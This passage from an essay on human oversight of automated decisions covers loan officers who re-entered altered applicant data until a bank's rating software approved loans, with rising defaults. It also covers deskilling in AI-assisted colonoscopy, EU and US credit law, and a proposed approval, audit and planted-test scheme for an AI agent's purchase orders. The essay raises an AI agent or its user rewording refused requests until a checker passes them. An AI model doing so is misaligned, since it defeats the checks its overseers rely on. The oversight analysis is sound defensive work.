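Each of these arrangements depends on honest records, but a sales target gives an officer a reason to distort them. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), Agarwal and Ben-David studied a bank that switched some officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. Those officers made 31 percent more loans, and their loans defaulted 28 percent more often.

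A bank might try to prevent this by taking away its loan officers' discretion. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined 242,011 applications at a large European bank that had done so. Officers typed in the customer's details, software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24, and nobody could overrule a refusal. But officers could change the details and try again, and they earned a bonus for each loan whether or not the customer later defaulted.

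In May 2009, for example, an officer entered an application for 4,000 euros from a customer who earned 1,900 euros a month and owed 23,000. The rating was 12, one grade worse than the 11 required. The officer raised the income to 1,950 and cut the debts to 10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then cancelled the application, entered debts of 19,000, got another refusal, changed the debts back to 10,000 and made the loan.

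Officers made more attempts when the first rating fell just short of the cutoff. When the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11, the extra attempts moved to ratings just short of the new cutoff. Some changes must have been honest corrections, but an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a 10 to 15 percent higher default rate. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), puts the cost to the bank at 1.5 percentage points of return on equity.

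The bank's ordinary systems kept only the last attempt. Berg and colleagues found the others in a risk-management system that most officers didn't know about and the bank rarely used. This suggests that a company should keep every version of a request that an AI agent or its user submits to an automatic checker, because if someone rewords a refused request until it passes, the final version will look ordinary.

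### Telling knowledge from favouritism

Discretion can also hide favours and prejudice. A loan officer might write "I know this family" in a file because they are well informed or because they are helping a friend, but the loans based on real knowledge should be repaid more often.

Suppose a model predicts that 15 percent of a group of applicants will default and recommends refusing them. An officer approves 400 of them anyway, and only 44, or 11 percent, default, so the officer seems to have useful information. The bank then looks separately at the 100 borrowers from the officer's home town and the other 300.

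| Borrowers | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the officer's home town | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| From elsewhere | 300 | 24 | 8% |

The officer judges strangers well but neighbours poorly. A gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. Whether the home-town loans did worse than the model predicted is less certain, because 20 defaults in 100 loans could easily be bad luck if the true rate were 15 percent. With only ten home-town loans, the bank could conclude nothing. It could still move home-town applications to another officer and keep using the first officer's judgment on strangers.

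Discrimination is harder to find this way because it often takes the form of refusals, and a refused applicant has no repayment record. The economist Gary Becker suggested looking at the people who do get loans. If officers demand more of one group, the members of that group who only just get approved should repay better than other borderline borrowers. The comparison has to focus on borderline cases because a group with many very safe applicants will repay better on average even if officers hold everyone to the same standard. A lender can also approve a small random share of the applications its officers wanted to refuse, if the loans are small enough for it to bear the losses.

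Overrides with a good repayment record can still be unlawful. American law forbids lenders to refuse people because of their race or sex, even if race or sex would help predict who repays. Reviewing overrides by outcome can therefore show that an officer has information, but the lender still has to ask what that information is.

### Whether people keep the skill

People who seldom do a task may get worse at it, and the best-known measurement of this comes from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived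 and 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found an adenoma in about one more patient in every 17, though the true fall in the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The AI may not have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so the doctors may have been busier (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Patients may also have differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres with higher initial rates, as we would also expect if those rates had been high by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

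Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration more than ability. Each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months seems a short time to lose that skill. Scientific American reports that Budzyń and colleagues suggest doctors with constant access to such tools may become less motivated and less focused. If that is what happened, the doctors need a reason to concentrate more than they need practice.

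Overseers of AI can also lose private information because colleagues stop sharing it with them. If an agent takes over a company's databases, the engineer who used to run them may still be able to spot a dangerous command, but her colleague no longer has a reason to tell her where he moved a customer's data. Training exercises can maintain her skill, but she would have to keep doing some of the real work to learn about recent changes like this. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly such knowledge fades.

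### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The high-risk list doesn't include systems that score only companies. Lenders don't have to comply with the high-risk rules for credit scoring until 2 December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them.

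Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

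A lender could meet most of these requirements with an officer who sees only the model's own file. The Act gives the overseer the power to disagree but doesn't require that she have information the system lacks or be rewarded for finding it. The organisational research suggests that authority alone may change few decisions.

American law affects soft information more directly. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The rule covers business loans too, though firms with revenue above $1 million get the reasons only if they ask.

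A loan officer can easily write and defend a reason such as "Income too low for the amount requested". An officer who refuses the fittings maker because her brother wants to sell his share also has a specific reason, but may have heard it in confidence. An officer who is merely uneasy has no specific reason to give. Lenders may therefore prefer to base refusals on hard information and save soft information for approvals, which need no explanation. This is a guess, but requiring reasons for refusals also has a clear benefit, because a refusal with stated reasons is easier to challenge if the real reason was prejudice.

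### Approving an AI agent's purchases

Suppose the software company lets an AI agent place its purchase orders, about 1,000 a month. Neither law applies, so the company can arrange oversight as it likes. The design below combines parts that researchers have tested separately, mostly in lending, but nobody seems to have tested them together. The figures are assumptions.

| Type of order | Orders a month | Who decides |
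|---|---|---|
| Up to $500, known supplier | 900 | The agent |
| $500 to $10,000, or any new supplier up to $10,000 | 90 | Head of the team that will use it |
| Over $10,000 | 10 | Team head and someone from finance, who must agree |

Team heads decide because they are the most likely to know something the agent doesn't. Say the agent wants to renew a one-year design software licence for 12 people at $6,000. The head of design first sees the item, the supplier, the price and anything unusual about the order, such as a price rise since last year. She knows the agent's recommendation is coming but doesn't see it yet. On the form, she answers whether she would buy the licence and whether she knows anything relevant that isn't on the screen.

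In this case she knows that eight of her 12 designers will leave in a reorganisation the company hasn't announced. She can't write that down, so the form lets her tick a box saying she has a reason she can't give. She then sees the agent's assessment, which favours renewal because all 12 designers used the software last month. The final decision is hers, and she has the agent renew for one month instead.

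The overseer can delay or stop an order without explaining why, but to push through an order that the agent has warned against, she must give a written reason that a colleague could check. This makes it harder for her to send business to a friend. She could still block orders to punish a supplier she dislikes, so finance counts the unexplained refusals for each supplier.

If she can write the fact down, the agent reassesses the order with the fact added before she decides. The company records her first answer, her fact, both of the agent's assessments and her final decision, along with every earlier version of the order. It can then see whether the agent's assessments correct her mistakes or lead her to drop good objections, as AI help led some raters to do in Shi and colleagues' study.

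The company also checks things that nobody asked about:

- It sends 18 small orders a month, chosen at random, to team heads through the same form.
- It plants ten faulty orders, such as one with a supplier's bank details changed, and cancels any that people approve. Staff know that such tests happen.
- A head from another team rereads 20 approvals.
- Three months later, it asks whether anyone is using the purchase. It asks about all 118 real orders that went to people and 100 that the agent placed alone.

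When an order is refused, there is no purchase whose usefulness the company can ask about later. For refused orders under $500, the company can place a random half anyway and see whether the purchases prove useful.

| Task | Cases a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team heads' decisions | 90 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Large orders (two people, 15 minutes each) | 10 | 30 | 5.0 |
| Random small orders | 18 | 4 | 1.2 |
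| Planted orders | 10 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Second readings | 20 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Questions about results | 218 | 1 | 3.6 |

That comes to 18.5 hours, or $1,480 at $80 an hour, not counting the cost of building the system. About $600 of this pays for checking whether the oversight works. Having people approve all 1,000 orders at four minutes each would cost about $5,300, and they would probably check each one less carefully. If a bad purchase wastes $1,500 on average, the design has to prevent about one a month that the agent would have made alone to cover its running cost.

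Team heads get their own results every quarter, including refusals that turned out to be needless, so that refusing isn't always the safest choice. The company shouldn't reward them for the number of orders they approve. It also shouldn't rank them, because ten team heads would each decide only about 110 orders a year, too few to tell skill from luck.

After a year, team heads will have seen 216 random small orders. If they report nothing that should have changed a decision, the true rate of such cases is probably below 1.4 percent, and the company could try raising the agent's limit to $1,000. If they report something for about ten orders, the company should look at what those orders had in common and send that kind to a person whatever the price. The planted orders help show whether a count of zero can be trusted. If team heads approve most of them, they aren't reading the orders, and the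 company can't conclude anything from their lack of reports on the rest.
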